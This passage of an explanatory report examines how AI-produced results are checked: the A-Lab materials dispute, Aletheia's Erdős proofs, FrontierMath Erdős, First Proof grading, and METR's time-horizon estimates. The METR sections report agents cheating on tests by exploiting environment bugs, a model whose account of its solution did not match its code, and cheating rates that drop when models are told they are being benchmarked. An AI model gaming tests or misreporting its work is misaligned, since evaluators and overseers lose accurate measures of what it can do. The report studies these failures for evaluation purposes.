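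Whether Ba2ZrSnO6 counts as a success depends on the definition. One of the four substances in the critics' fit, BaSn0.5Zr0.5O3, contains the same elements in the same proportions as the target, so its presence would count as a success under the corrected definition. The critics consider it a known compound, so in their view the experiment discovered nothing. If the critics' 21% estimate is right, the sample would also fail the 50% threshold that the laboratory used to decide when to stop.

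The corrected supplement largely supports the critics on novelty. For 44 of the 57 targets, it lists earlier reports of the target or a closely related composition. Only four of the other 13 are among the 42 targets that the A-Lab or its staff made or may have made. The team originally believed that 52 of 58 targets were unreported, which was therefore far too optimistic, although some of the listed reports describe a related composition rather than the target itself.

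The same list suggests that the laboratory was much better at making compounds that had already been reported. It made 38 of the 44 targets with an earlier report but only 4 of the 13 without one, if inconclusive results and those obtained with human help count as successes. The exact rates are uncertain with so few targets, but the gap is large. A success rate based mostly on previously reported compounds would therefore be a poor guide to how well a search for new ones would do.

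Some disagreements about the materials' identity remain. Leeman and colleagues judged half of the fits in their table too poor to support any conclusion, while the A-Lab team says that its new fits support 36 identifications. The correction has better evidence on whether a target was present, because the team worked from the original measurements and reviewers examined the results. However, the team was assessing its own work, and some choices in a refinement depend on judgement.

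Both rechecks reused the original X-ray data, which cannot settle other disputes. For example, CaNi(PO3)4, a previously unreported calcium nickel phosphate, should give almost the same X-ray pattern as a known phosphate that contains nickel but no calcium. The critics say that without a separate measurement of the elements in the sample, or another technique such as neutron diffraction, nobody can confirm that the calcium entered the crystal. The corrected paper says that future laboratories would benefit from adding electron microscopy and mass spectrometry.

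The remaining dispute is over whether an ordered compound and its disordered version are the same material. The A-Lab team counts the disordered version as a successful synthesis of the target. Leeman and colleagues object that disorder can change a material's magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties, so a prediction about the ordered compound may not hold for the powder the lab made. The critics' definition is more useful to someone who wants the predicted properties.

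The human recheck removed only four of the 40 reported successes as inconclusive. It mattered more for how the other 36 should be interpreted, because readers of the original paper would have taken them for discoveries.

### Expert confirmation in later laboratories

Later projects have involved people before publication, although they still define success differently. In *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery*, Prein, O'Leary and colleagues (2025) used software to narrow 4.4 million predicted structures to about 500. They then used a language model with web search to assess whether anyone had already made each one, and an expert removed unrealistic or familiar-looking compounds. The team tried to make 24 of the remaining compounds but could not analyse eight of the samples because they stuck to their containers.

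For the other 16, a program suggested which compounds were present and people checked its suggestions before an automated refinement. The researchers then compared the result with alternative explanations. They concluded that seven of the 16 samples contained the target. They left the eight stuck samples out of this count because they regard them as unfinished. Counting those eight as failures would lower the success rate from 44% to 29%.

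The target made up only 3.3% of one of the seven samples counted as successes. The researchers accepted it because adding the target to the fit explained several peaks that known compounds of the same metals could not. The sample would have failed the A-Lab's 50% threshold. In another sample, the fit put the target below 1.5%, and the researchers rejected that result as implausible. Success rates are hard to compare between laboratories that require such different amounts of the target.

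Expert confirmation of the patterns also did not show that the materials were new, because identifying what a sample contains and searching the literature for it are separate tasks, as they are in mathematics. The team had made either the target or another crystal form of it in nine samples. For six of these, it later found the same or a similar structure in the databases, despite earlier checks by the language model and the expert.

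*Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter definition of success. The researchers tried to make 34 compounds that large databases list as stable or nearly stable, and they counted a full success only if the predicted ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before. They first identified the contents of each sample by hand, then repeated the work with an automated search that had to consider the known compounds and a disordered version of every ordered structure. AI models wrote analysis code and ran refinements under instruction, and the researchers checked the output and made the final decisions.

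Eight of the 34 targets formed an ordered compound of the right composition. Three of those were already known, which the team learned from a more thorough literature search only after choosing the targets. A 1974 paper had listed the composition of a fourth without giving its structure, and the structure type of a fifth was already known for the same elements in different proportions. The other three, 9% of the targets, were entirely new compounds. Ten of the 34 targets formed disordered versions of the predicted compounds, the same problem Leeman and colleagues had found in the A-Lab's results.

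The team also reported that its check could not distinguish between ordered and disordered structures for three of the ten disordered samples, because both fitted equally well. Two of these samples contain iron and cobalt, which differ by a single electron, so the peaks that would reveal their ordering are at most 0.04% as strong as the main peak. The team listed all three as disordered but marked both possibilities on its chart.

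The 9% is not a general base rate for predicted materials, because it comes from metallic compounds made by melting, whereas the A-Lab mostly made oxides and phosphates. The choice of targets also evidently matters a great deal. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe an earlier project that chose 16 targets from a single well-understood chemical family and made 15 of them in the predicted form. In their own experiment, all eight compounds that formed were among the 11 that met three conditions: a low predicted chance of disorder, a calculated energy below that of competing compounds, and a structure that would not spontaneously distort. Because the team found this pattern after seeing the results, it needs to be tested on new targets.

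Chemists can also check the experiments that an agent reports as failures. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) gave an agent control of an instrument that separates a mixture and measures the masses of its molecules. The agent compared 28 small reactions, including four controls, to find the best way to make a known dye. It reported that two samples had probably failed to transfer into the instrument and that a third had transferred badly. Organic chemists confirmed its failure assignments. If an agent mistook a failed transfer for a reaction that made no product, it could reject a good recipe, and a check of only its reported successes would miss the error. Three cases are too few to estimate how often an agent makes that mistake.

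The team checked the reported successes in three ways. Three organic chemists independently reviewed the evidence that the product was the intended dye. The researchers also made the dye by a published method, and it gave the same signals in the instrument as the product did. They then measured the product again with the instrument maker's software. The agent had put the best results for three of the weaker oxidants (the chemicals that drive the reaction) at 6.8% to 8.2% of the top result, and the separate measurement gave 7.4% to 8.2%.

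A reference sample is a stronger check than any in the A-Lab dispute, but it was available only because the dye was already known. New materials usually have no such sample, so identifying them depends much more on ruling out known alternatives, which takes expert time. Prein and colleagues finished all their experiments in three days, but Leeman and colleagues warn that a robotic laboratory may be no faster than an ordinary one if human analysis remains the slowest step.

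## Seven hundred Erdős problems and three ways of checking proofs

A proof is easier to check than a powder because everything a reader needs is on the page. But when mathematicians reviewed an AI agent's proofs in the winter of 2025–26, they had the same trouble as the A-Lab in determining whether results were new, and this took them longer than checking the mathematics.

The proofs answered questions that Paul Erdős, one of the most prolific mathematicians of the twentieth century, had left scattered through his papers. Since 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom has collected these questions on a website that marks each one as open or solved. At the end of October 2025 the site listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open, but a problem marked open may already have been solved. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that the solutions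 are often as scattered as the questions, and that most mathematicians may have forgotten one that appeared decades ago. Using GPT-5, Sawhney and Sellke found published solutions to ten problems that the site had not marked as solved.

### From 700 problems to 13 answers

Between 2 and 9 December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent, on the 700 problems the site then marked as open. Aletheia writes a proof in ordinary mathematical prose, checks it with a built-in verifier and revises it. The verifier passed 212 responses as potentially correct.

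Human grading had two rounds. Most of the mathematicians in the first round were not specialists in the relevant fields, and the team accepted rougher judgements in exchange for speed. That round narrowed the list to 27 candidates. Specialists on the team then examined those carefully and consulted outside experts when a proof was right but might not be new.

The graders gave a definite mark to 200 of the 212 responses and found 137 of them fundamentally flawed. The verifier's precision depends on what counts as a success among the rest:

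| Standard | Responses that meet it | Precision (out of 200) | Passes to read per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technically correct | 63 | 31.5% | 3.2 |
| Correct on the intended question | 13 | 6.5% | 15 |
| Apparently new, January 2026 count | 5 | 2.5% | 40 |
| Apparently new, February 2026 count | 4 | 2% | 50 |

The team marked the other 12 responses as ambiguous, some because the question was open-ended. Depending on how many of them should have passed, technical precision could be from 30% to 35%, and precision on the intended question from 6% to 12%.

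The final count of technically correct answers was 63, so at least 36 of them never reached the shortlist of 27, presumably because the first graders could see that they answered the wrong question. Fast grading by non-specialists also risks rejecting a good proof. The specialists concentrated on the 27, so they could easily have overlooked such a mistake among the other 185.

Of the four results that still appear to be new, two are full solutions (problems 652 and 1051) and two answer one part of a longer problem. The other nine of the 13 were not new. Aletheia had found five of them in the literature and had produced its own proofs of four that people later found elsewhere. The team thinks none of the four new results would make a research paper by itself and some are at the level of a student exercise, although the solution to 1051 led to a paper with a more general theorem.

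Even "technically correct" involved some judgement. The answer to problem 652 cited a theorem that the team could not find and used the wrong exponents from a similar one. The team still counted it as correct because the argument worked with the right exponents.

The original answer to Problem 1051 justified an important step by saying that "standard comparison theorems" implied it. Four of the five mathematicians who graded the answer found this acceptable, but the fifth thought it too loose, and they still disagreed after discussing it. The team therefore published an answer from a different run, which had a small error of its own. A team member has formalised the solution in Lean, which settles whether the final argument works, but the graders could still disagree about the original answer.

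### Why 13 out of 700 is not a success rate

Dividing 13 by 700 gives 1.9%, but this is not a reliable measure of how often Aletheia solves open problems. Five of the 13 were successful literature searches, and counting only the apparently new results gives 0.6%. The denominator is also unreliable, because some of the 700 problems had already been solved, some were misprinted or too vague to have a definite answer, and nobody knows how many of each there were.

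The larger gap is the 488 problems for which the verifier passed nothing. Feng and colleagues explain that they could not have evaluated the agent's output on all 700 problems, so people graded only what the verifier passed. Their count of 13 therefore includes only successes that the verifier passed, and we can't tell from it how many others the verifier rejected. If 1% of the 488 rejected responses correctly answered the intended question, the total would rise from 13 to about 18.

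There is a little indirect evidence about what Aletheia missed. By early February 2026, other groups had used AI systems to solve six problems (205, 281, 401, 543, 728 and 729) that were almost certainly among the 700 but are not among Aletheia's 13. Aletheia may never have found a good proof of any of them, or its verifier or a human grader may have rejected one. Only grading a sample of the rejected responses could show how often the verifier wrongly rejected good proofs.

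The team gave its failures this much prominence on the advice of the mathematician Terence Tao. Feng and colleagues point out that evidence that AI speeds up mathematics tends to consist of cases where it did, and leaves out the hours people spend on wrong proofs, subtle errors, and searches for earlier work that the AI may have copied.

### Reading the question and searching the literature

The last step of the project was the longest and hardest. The team had to work out whether the correct proofs answered the intended questions and whether anyone had found them before. The number of apparently new results fell from nine to five by the time the paper appeared, and later to four. All the reductions came from checking the literature, not from errors in the proofs.

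In most of the 50 answers that were technically correct but did not address the intended problem, Aletheia had used a legitimate but unintended meaning of a technical term. "Completeness", for example, has a strong sense and a weak one. The unintended reading often made the problem trivial. Bloom's site explains its conventions, but the team had not given them to the agent. A better prompt would probably have prevented many of these answers.

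No prompt would have helped with problem 75. It concerns graphs, which are sets of points with links between some of them. A graph's chromatic number is the smallest number of colours that lets someone colour every point without giving two linked points the same colour. The problem asks for an infinite graph whose chromatic number is ℵ₁, the smallest uncountable infinity, but whose finite pieces all contain many points with no links among them. (For any ε > 0, a large enough piece with n points must contain more than n^(1−ε) such points.)

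Aletheia used a theorem from 2020 to show, correctly, that such a graph exists. Another DeepMind model proved a stronger version that the site also mentioned. Its argument was essentially the one in a 1982 paper that Erdős co-wrote, and the team struggled to tell from the logs whether the model had rediscovered or reproduced it.

After consulting outside experts, the team learned that both models had been working on the wrong question. The intended problem also requires the graph to have only ℵ₁ points, and the graph in the second model's proof has more. Bloom's site had accurately copied the wording from a 1995 paper in which Erdős misstated the problem, though he had stated it correctly in two other papers. Comparing the proof with the website, or the website with its source, would not have exposed the error, so finding it required people who knew what Erdős had meant to ask.

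Problem 397 is a simpler example of a correct answer that turned out not to be new. Write C(k) for the number of ways to choose k objects from 2k, so that C(2) = 6 and C(3) = 20. The problem asks whether only finitely many products of these numbers equal another such product when all the numbers involved are different. Aletheia found infinitely many. For every k from 3 upwards,

C(k) · C(2k − 2) · C(8k² − 8k + 2) = C(k − 1) · C(2k) · C(8k² − 8k + 1)

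When k is 3, this becomes C(3) · C(4) · C(50) = C(2) · C(6) · C(49). The ratio of C(x) to C(x − 1) is 2(2x − 1)/x, so C(50) is 3.96 times C(49). Dividing both sides by C(49) leaves 20 · 70 · 3.96 on the left and 6 · 924 on the right, and both equal 5,544. The general case needs only a few more lines of algebra.

Finding out whether the result was already known took much longer. Another group later found the same counterexample with GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, an AI system that writes Lean proofs. People discovered only after that that the 2012 test for choosing China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad had contained an essentially identical question, which one forum poster had called "too easy".

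Other rediscoveries were even harder to find. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers problem 1089, but the paper's authors apparently didn't know they were answering a question of Erdős, so a search for his name would probably miss it. According to its log, Aletheia never opened the paper, though it mentioned the sequel many times. Feng and colleagues think this is probably a case of what they call "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces something from its training data without attribution.

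The count fell from five to four because of problem 935. After the paper appeared, the mathematician Wouter van Doorn noticed that he had posted the same construction on the site on 20 November 2025, under a different problem. The log shows that Aletheia did not visit that page, and the comment was too recent to be in the underlying model's training data, so Aletheia seems to have rediscovered the construction independently. For problem 1089, no such date could rule out the training data as a source, and a log shows only what an agent opened during a run.

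A reader can finish checking a proof but can't be sure that a search for earlier work is complete. Feng and colleagues describe their classification as an upper bound on novelty. They find it plausible that people discovered the remaining results years ago and never thought them worth publishing.

### Sixty-eight problems fixed in advance

Bloom has criticised the use of his site as a benchmark, partly because the problems differ so much in difficulty and importance. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, published in September 2026, he and Tom Adamczewski of the research group Epoch AI assessed difficulty and importance before any AI system started work. Bloom went through 652 problems that were still open and chose the 65 that seemed hardest and most interesting. A solution to any of them, positive or negative, had to merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human had produced it. The 65 problems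 became 68 conjectures because two of them needed more than one statement.

Each conjecture has a fixed statement in Lean, and an AI system must prove either the statement or its negation. The statements for 50 of the conjectures came from the Formal Conjectures collection. When a problem had several versions, Bloom selected the one that best represented it. Software translated the other 18 conjectures into Lean, and Bloom reviewed every translation.

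A program called Comparator decides whether a submission counts. It checks that the submission proves exactly the trusted statement, with the same definitions, and uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. It then runs the whole proof through the kernel, Lean's small checking program. The agent works in a separate environment without network access, and only its proof file leaves that environment. These precautions block several ways of cheating, such as redefining a term to make the conjecture trivial or turning off the kernel's checks.

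Five models made one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra disproved problem 74 and proved problem 126. The other four models, OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, resolved none of the conjectures.

The budget rule excluded one real solution. In the same run, Astra disproved problem 1, which dates from 1931 and which Erdős called perhaps his "first serious problem". OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, so the test software calculated its costs at roughly half the eventual rate. At the correct prices, the disproof cost $405, which was over budget, so the team left it out of the score.

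Further attempts with larger budgets and different settings brought the total to five conjectures. Together, the attempts cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. Astra disproved problem 74 in all six attempts and proved problem 126 in all four. But it proved problems 548 and 571 in only one of three attempts each, so a score based on a single attempt depends partly on luck. The team reports these extra results separately because it had not fixed the number of attempts or their budgets in advance.

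Unlike Aletheia's 13 out of 700, the 2 out of 68 is a real success rate, because the list, the budget and the criterion were fixed and every attempt counts. But the 68 problems were unusually hard, so comparing the two percentages would not show which system is better. AI has also done more with Erdős's questions than Aletheia's modest results suggest. Bloom calls the later AI solutions of three famous problems, including the unit distance conjecture, a watershed.

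Nobody had to read a flawed proof to produce the benchmark score, whereas the Aletheia team marked 137 of them. But the benchmark misses an unknown number of successes. A model can find a correct argument and then run out of money while translating it into Lean, especially if the argument relies on published theorems that Lean's library lacks. Comparator also gives no credit for a proof that a conjecture would imply some famous unsolved problem, even though mathematicians often accept such a result as final.

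### Thirty referees and thirty-nine proofs

First Proof is a project in which mathematicians set problems from their own unpublished research. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested four AI systems on ten such problems. The contributors had already solved each problem with a proof of at most eight pages, which another expert had checked. One system was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. University teams had built the other three, which coordinate calls to publicly available models. The organisers ran all the tests themselves to rule out human help. One system produced no solution to one problem for technical reasons, which left 39 solutions.

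Thirty specialists, three for each problem, graded the solutions at a two-day meeting in June 2026. Each solution had a random animal name instead of the system's name and went to two or three referees, for a total of between 78 and 117 reports, or roughly three or four per person. Referees could ask one another for mathematical clarification but had to reach their own judgements.

Referees graded each proof as essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject, and the first two grades counted as passes. When some referees asked how to distinguish between grades, the editors gave them a test for proofs with an error or gap. A proof needed only minor revisions if the referee was confident that another expert could fix the problem without anyone having to check the correction. Otherwise it needed major revisions. A correct and comprehensible proof could not receive a grade below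 minor revisions, however poor its writing or citations.

Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. For two more, the best solution needed major revisions. No system made substantial progress on the last problem, which was in metric geometry. The count of seven combines the results of four systems, so it doesn't show how often any one of them was right. One system solved a problem about random differential equations with a new approach that impressed the referees.

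The solutions were often criticized for explaining routine steps in great detail and difficult ones too little. Some solutions justified a key claim by appeal to "standard arguments", much like the disputed step in Aletheia's answer to problem 1051. Others cited papers that did not contain the results attributed to them.

Referees also found that several solutions to one geometry problem had borrowed from an earlier paper by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem. The solutions followed his phrasing, in places line by line, and reused his terms and labels without citing the paper. Abouzaid and colleagues write that they would have flagged a human author for plagiarism. The grading rule still allowed such solutions to pass because it put correctness first.

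The editors combined the referees' reports on each solution into a single verdict, so headline results such as a count of seven problems show little about how often the referees disagreed. The organisers also published the individual reports. In one recorded disagreement about difficulty, the two mathematicians who set the first problem had needed several days to solve it, whereas a referee thought that an expert who knew certain recent papers could do it in a few hours.

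An earlier batch of ten First Proof problems, in February 2026, had no formal grading. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) credits Aletheia with solving six of them because a majority of assessors accepted its solutions. A majority can overrule an assessor who has found a real gap, as the fifth grader of problem 1051 believed they had. The editors' test for minor revisions improves on voting because it makes each referee decide whether someone would need to check the repair.

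### What a formal proof settles

The three projects assigned the same jobs to different people, and at different times:

| | Aletheia | FrontierMath Erdős | First Proof, second batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 700 marked open | 68 open conjectures, chosen for interest | 10 solved but unpublished |
| Who settles what the question means | Experts, after the search | Bloom and earlier contributors, before it | The person who set the problem, before it |
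| Who checks the proof | The agent's verifier, then mathematicians | Comparator and Lean's kernel | Two or three referees |
| Who checks novelty | Experts, after the search | Bloom before it, experts after it | The person who set the problem before it, referees after it |

Lean's kernel checks the steps of a proof better than any referee. It would not have accepted an appeal to "standard comparison theorems" without a proof of that step, so five graders would have had no reason to disagree about it. But the kernel's result covers only the formal statement and, as *From Solvers to Research* notes, depends on the declared axioms and libraries. People still have to judge what the statement means and whether the result is new.

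In the Aletheia case, a perfect formal checker would have removed all 137 flawed responses and kept all 63 correct ones. Precision on the intended question would have risen from 6.5% to 21%, and precision for new results from 2% to 6%. People would have avoided most of the reading, but about four out of five of the remaining answers would still have failed to address the intended question.

Fixing the formal statements in advance would have dealt with many of those. An agent that has to prove a particular statement can't choose its own meaning for "completeness". Fixing the statements also saves human effort, because someone reviews each one only once, however many systems attempt it. FrontierMath Erdős used 68 statements for 340 benchmark attempts.

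But a reviewer can approve a formal statement that is faithful to a faulty source. If someone had put problem 75 into Lean as the website gave it, the kernel would have accepted a proof of the wrong statement. A problem can also have several reasonable readings. FrontierMath Erdős describes an earlier search over 353 formal statements of Erdős problems, in which an agent resolved nine. Those nine statements covered seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously solved. In problem 741, where the difficulty was the word "density", the agent disproved the claim under one definition and proved it under another, and a third version remained open.

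Choosing the problems in advance saves less of the work of checking novelty. Even a careful list can contain problems that somebody has already solved. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of research problems for testing AI systems, dropped one item on re-review because the answer was already in the literature, and another after a fault was found in the preprint that was supposed to contain the solution. First Proof lost two candidate problems in preliminary tests. An AI system immediately reduced one to a published result, and an AI search found a paper from which the other's answer followed quickly. Such checks are practical for a few dozen candidates but would be a major project for 700. Bloom's 65 problems are probably safer than most, since specialists have studied many of them for decades.

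An open problem can also be solvable with old ideas. First Proof therefore had contributors record, before the tests, what was new in their own proofs and how hard they expected the problem to be. Schwartz wrote that a good graduate student who knew his earlier paper could solve his problem fairly quickly, but that someone who didn't know it might need years. Three systems solved it, all by adapting the proof in that paper. His advance statement makes it much easier to judge how significant their success was, though somebody still had to compare the proofs.

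For the FrontierMath Erdős solutions, that comparison has hardly begun. After what it calls a superficial examination, the team believes the six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments. It also says that people have not yet properly digested any of the five solutions. Bloom has written informal explanations to serve until experts prepare full papers.

His reading has already added to the formal result. Problem 74 concerns infinite graphs in which every finite piece with n points can be coloured with two colours after deleting at most f(n) links. Erdős and his co-authors suspected that such a graph could still need infinitely many colours, however slowly f(n) grows. The formal proof shows that three colours always suffice for some slowly growing f(n), but the certified theorem does not specify which. Bloom worked through the argument and found that it appears to hold when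 f(n) is about log n / log log n.

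## Agent successes that METR reclassifies as cheating

FrontierMath Erdős used a separate environment and a trusted checker to block cheating before it could affect a score. Most software tests are easier to get around, so evaluators also have to look for cheating afterwards. METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI agents, has people review suspicious successes and counts a run as a failure if the agent cheated. This rule lowered METR's estimate of one OpenAI model's ability by about a quarter in 2025, and its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol by a factor of more than 20 in June 2026.

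### From scored runs to a time horizon

METR summarises an agent's ability as a 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that the agent has a 50% chance of completing, measured by the time a skilled person needs. An agent with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person two hours, however long the agent itself takes. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) warned readers not to confuse it with how long an agent can work independently.

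METR described the procedure in its November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. People, mostly paid contractors, had done the tasks to establish how long each one takes. The agent then attempted 170 tasks, and software scored its attempts, for example by running tests that the agent could not see. METR fitted a curve to the results, which in its simplest form is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

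where P is the agent's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, k sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the chance is 50%.

The software can give a passing score to an agent that has not done the task. METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows, instead of solving the task within the expected limits. An AI monitor flags runs that may involve cheating, and people review them. If the reviewers confirm cheating, the run counts as a failure.

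The monitor flagged 27 of 385 GPT-5.1-Codex-Max runs, and reviewers confirmed 14 as cheating. Relying on the monitor alone would have disqualified the 13 runs that reviewers cleared. The monitor had caught 95% of a set of known cheating runs by other models, so it probably missed few cases here, unless the new model cheated in unfamiliar ways. The 14 confirmed runs were about 4% of the total, but counting them as failures reduced the model's time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes.

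METR staff also read many of the failed runs and identified seven tasks that were ambiguous or assumed tools the agent didn't have. Leaving those tasks out raised the horizon by about 28%. METR calls this procedure highly biased because staff looked for faulty tasks only among the failures, so the correction was likely to raise the estimate.

### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had not yet released. The detected cheating rate was higher than for any public model that METR had tested with the same basic agent software. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

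| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (the standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none published |

The top of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. How cheating is counted also determines how the model ranks against its competitors. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts the 11.3-hour result roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The technology news site The Decoder notes that Claude Mythos Preview had earlier reached at least 16 hours, so GPT-5.6 Sol was either behind that model or far ahead of it.

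METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust. The result under the standard rule depends heavily on which runs the reviewers catch. That rule also takes a cheating run as evidence that the agent could not do the task, when the agent may never have seriously tried to do it honestly. Counting cheating runs as successes wrongly takes them as evidence that the agent could do the task, and it produces a number far outside the range that the tasks can measure. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder.

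Discarding the runs is fair only if the agent is as likely to cheat on tasks it could solve as on tasks it couldn't. If it cheats mostly when it is stuck, it would otherwise have failed most of those runs, so discarding them inflates its success rate. The success rate will be too low if the agent cheats mostly on tasks it could have solved. For GPT-5.6 Sol, discarding the runs also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

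METR therefore relied instead on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, the model's developer. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones. OpenAI also had the right to review the summary before publication. METR says that the review did not change its conclusions, but cautions the public against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

### How two runs can move the estimate

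A small invented example shows why the treatment of a few runs matters so much. Suppose an agent makes 24 attempts at tasks of three lengths and cheats in two of them, both on the longest tasks:

| Time a person needs | Attempts | Honest successes | Honest failures | Cheating runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 hours | 10 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 16 hours | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Fitting the curve to these runs, weighted equally, gives a horizon of about 7 hours if the two cheating runs count as failures, about 13 hours if they are discarded, and about 72 hours if they count as successes.

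The last figure is so high because the agent now passes three of its four attempts at the 16-hour tasks, slightly better than its record on the 4-hour tasks. Success hardly falls as the tasks get longer, so the curve does not drop to 50% anywhere in the data, and the software has to extend it to more than four times the length of the longest task. Changing two failures at 4 hours into successes would raise the horizon only from 7 hours to about 11, because there are more runs of that length and the 16-hour failures would still lower the curve.

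Other choices in the analysis also affect the horizon, though apparently less than this. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined the human times, which METR had treated as exactly known. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. However, the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend across models is therefore much more reliable than any single model's horizon.

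The shape of the curve is another assumption. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to results from 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are not much harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. They conclude that raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

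More long tasks would make the estimates less sensitive to a few decisions about cheating. METR already had too few when it tested Claude Mythos 5, also in June. It reports in its summary of that evaluation that 38 of its hardest software tasks were not enough to put an upper limit on what the model could do (METR, 2026). METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes capabilities as getting harder to measure.

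Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one open-ended task, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff scored the designs and found none useful. Open-ended tasks are harder to score automatically, so the measurement depends more on people's judgement.

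### Cheating or ingenuity

METR's rule may count a clever but legitimate solution as cheating, because the definition refers to "expected evaluation constraints" and a task's designer may not have written all of these down. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation, METR disqualified only the runs that it considered unambiguous cheating, which helps avoid rejecting a solution just because a reviewer didn't expect it. Another reviewer could still judge some runs differently, and with so few long tasks, disagreement over two or three runs could change the result considerably.

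Whether the rule is cautious also depends on the estimate's purpose. A company that wants working software gains nothing from an agent that exploits a fault in the test, so it should count cheating as failure. METR uses horizons partly to judge whether a model could be dangerous, and for that purpose underestimating is the worse mistake. It therefore also calculated a deliberately generous figure for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by counting the cheating runs as successes and leaving out the seven faulty tasks. METR considered the resulting horizon of about 5 hours 15 minutes still far from concerning, so the dispute over cheating did not affect its conclusion. The generous figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was too large to support the same conclusion.

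Cheating rates also depend on the prompt. METR believes that the instructions in its agent software and the exact wording of a task can both affect them. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested this in an environment designed to tempt models into cheating. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. These results are tentative and come from a couple of days' work, but they suggest that a cheating rate measured under one prompt may not apply under another, and that the size of the difference varies by model.

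In a separate test, peralice ran Fable 5.2 on a benchmark still in development, and an automated grader marked some runs as cheating. When peralice first skimmed those runs, the grader seemed to be wrong, because Fable 5.2's description of its solutions sounded honest. A closer look showed that the description did not match the code. To avoid wrongly clearing such runs, a reviewer has to examine what the agent produced before accepting its explanation, as with false completion reports.

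### Code that passes its tests but fails review

An agent can also lose a reported success without cheating if its code passes every test but the project's maintainers would reject it.

METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) compared passing the original developers' tests with being ready to merge, using 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff examined 15 of its submissions, one per task, and judged that none was ready to merge. Only four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and most also had problems with documentation and formatting. One had a fault in its core function that the developers' tests did not detect.

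METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to fix each of the four submissions, about a third of the average time the original developers had taken to do the tasks. The submissions were therefore useful drafts, but a count of successes would have presented them as finished work. The result did little more than justify a larger study, because there were so few submissions and METR's staff stood in for the projects' own developers.

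METR (2026) reported that larger study in March. METR recruited four active maintainers (the people who decide which changes a project accepts) from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers said whether they would merge each patch and, if not, why. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 and covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues.

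As controls, METR also gave the maintainers 47 patches by human developers that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers knew that some patches were by people but not which ones, and they accepted only 68% of the controls. Without the controls, METR might have blamed the AI for every rejection of an AI-written patch, even though maintainers would also reject about a third of the code their own projects had accepted.

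METR corrected for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% becomes an adjusted score of 50%. After the correction, roughly half of the test-passing AI patches would still not have been merged. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automated tests, compared with 35 points lower before the correction.

The adjustment is uncertain because it depends on only 47 human patches. The true acceptance rate for such patches could plausibly be from 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted score in METR's example from 63% to 43%. METR's published error margins do not include this uncertainty. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which were already part of the projects. If that made them more lenient, the 68% acceptance rate is too high and the adjusted scores for AI are too low.

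The time horizon is also much shorter when the standard is maintainers' approval instead of passing tests. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, it fell from about 50 minutes to about 8. METR considers the large gap reliable but the exact horizons less so, because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths and the curve again has to be extrapolated beyond them.

### Reviewers who ask for more than the task did

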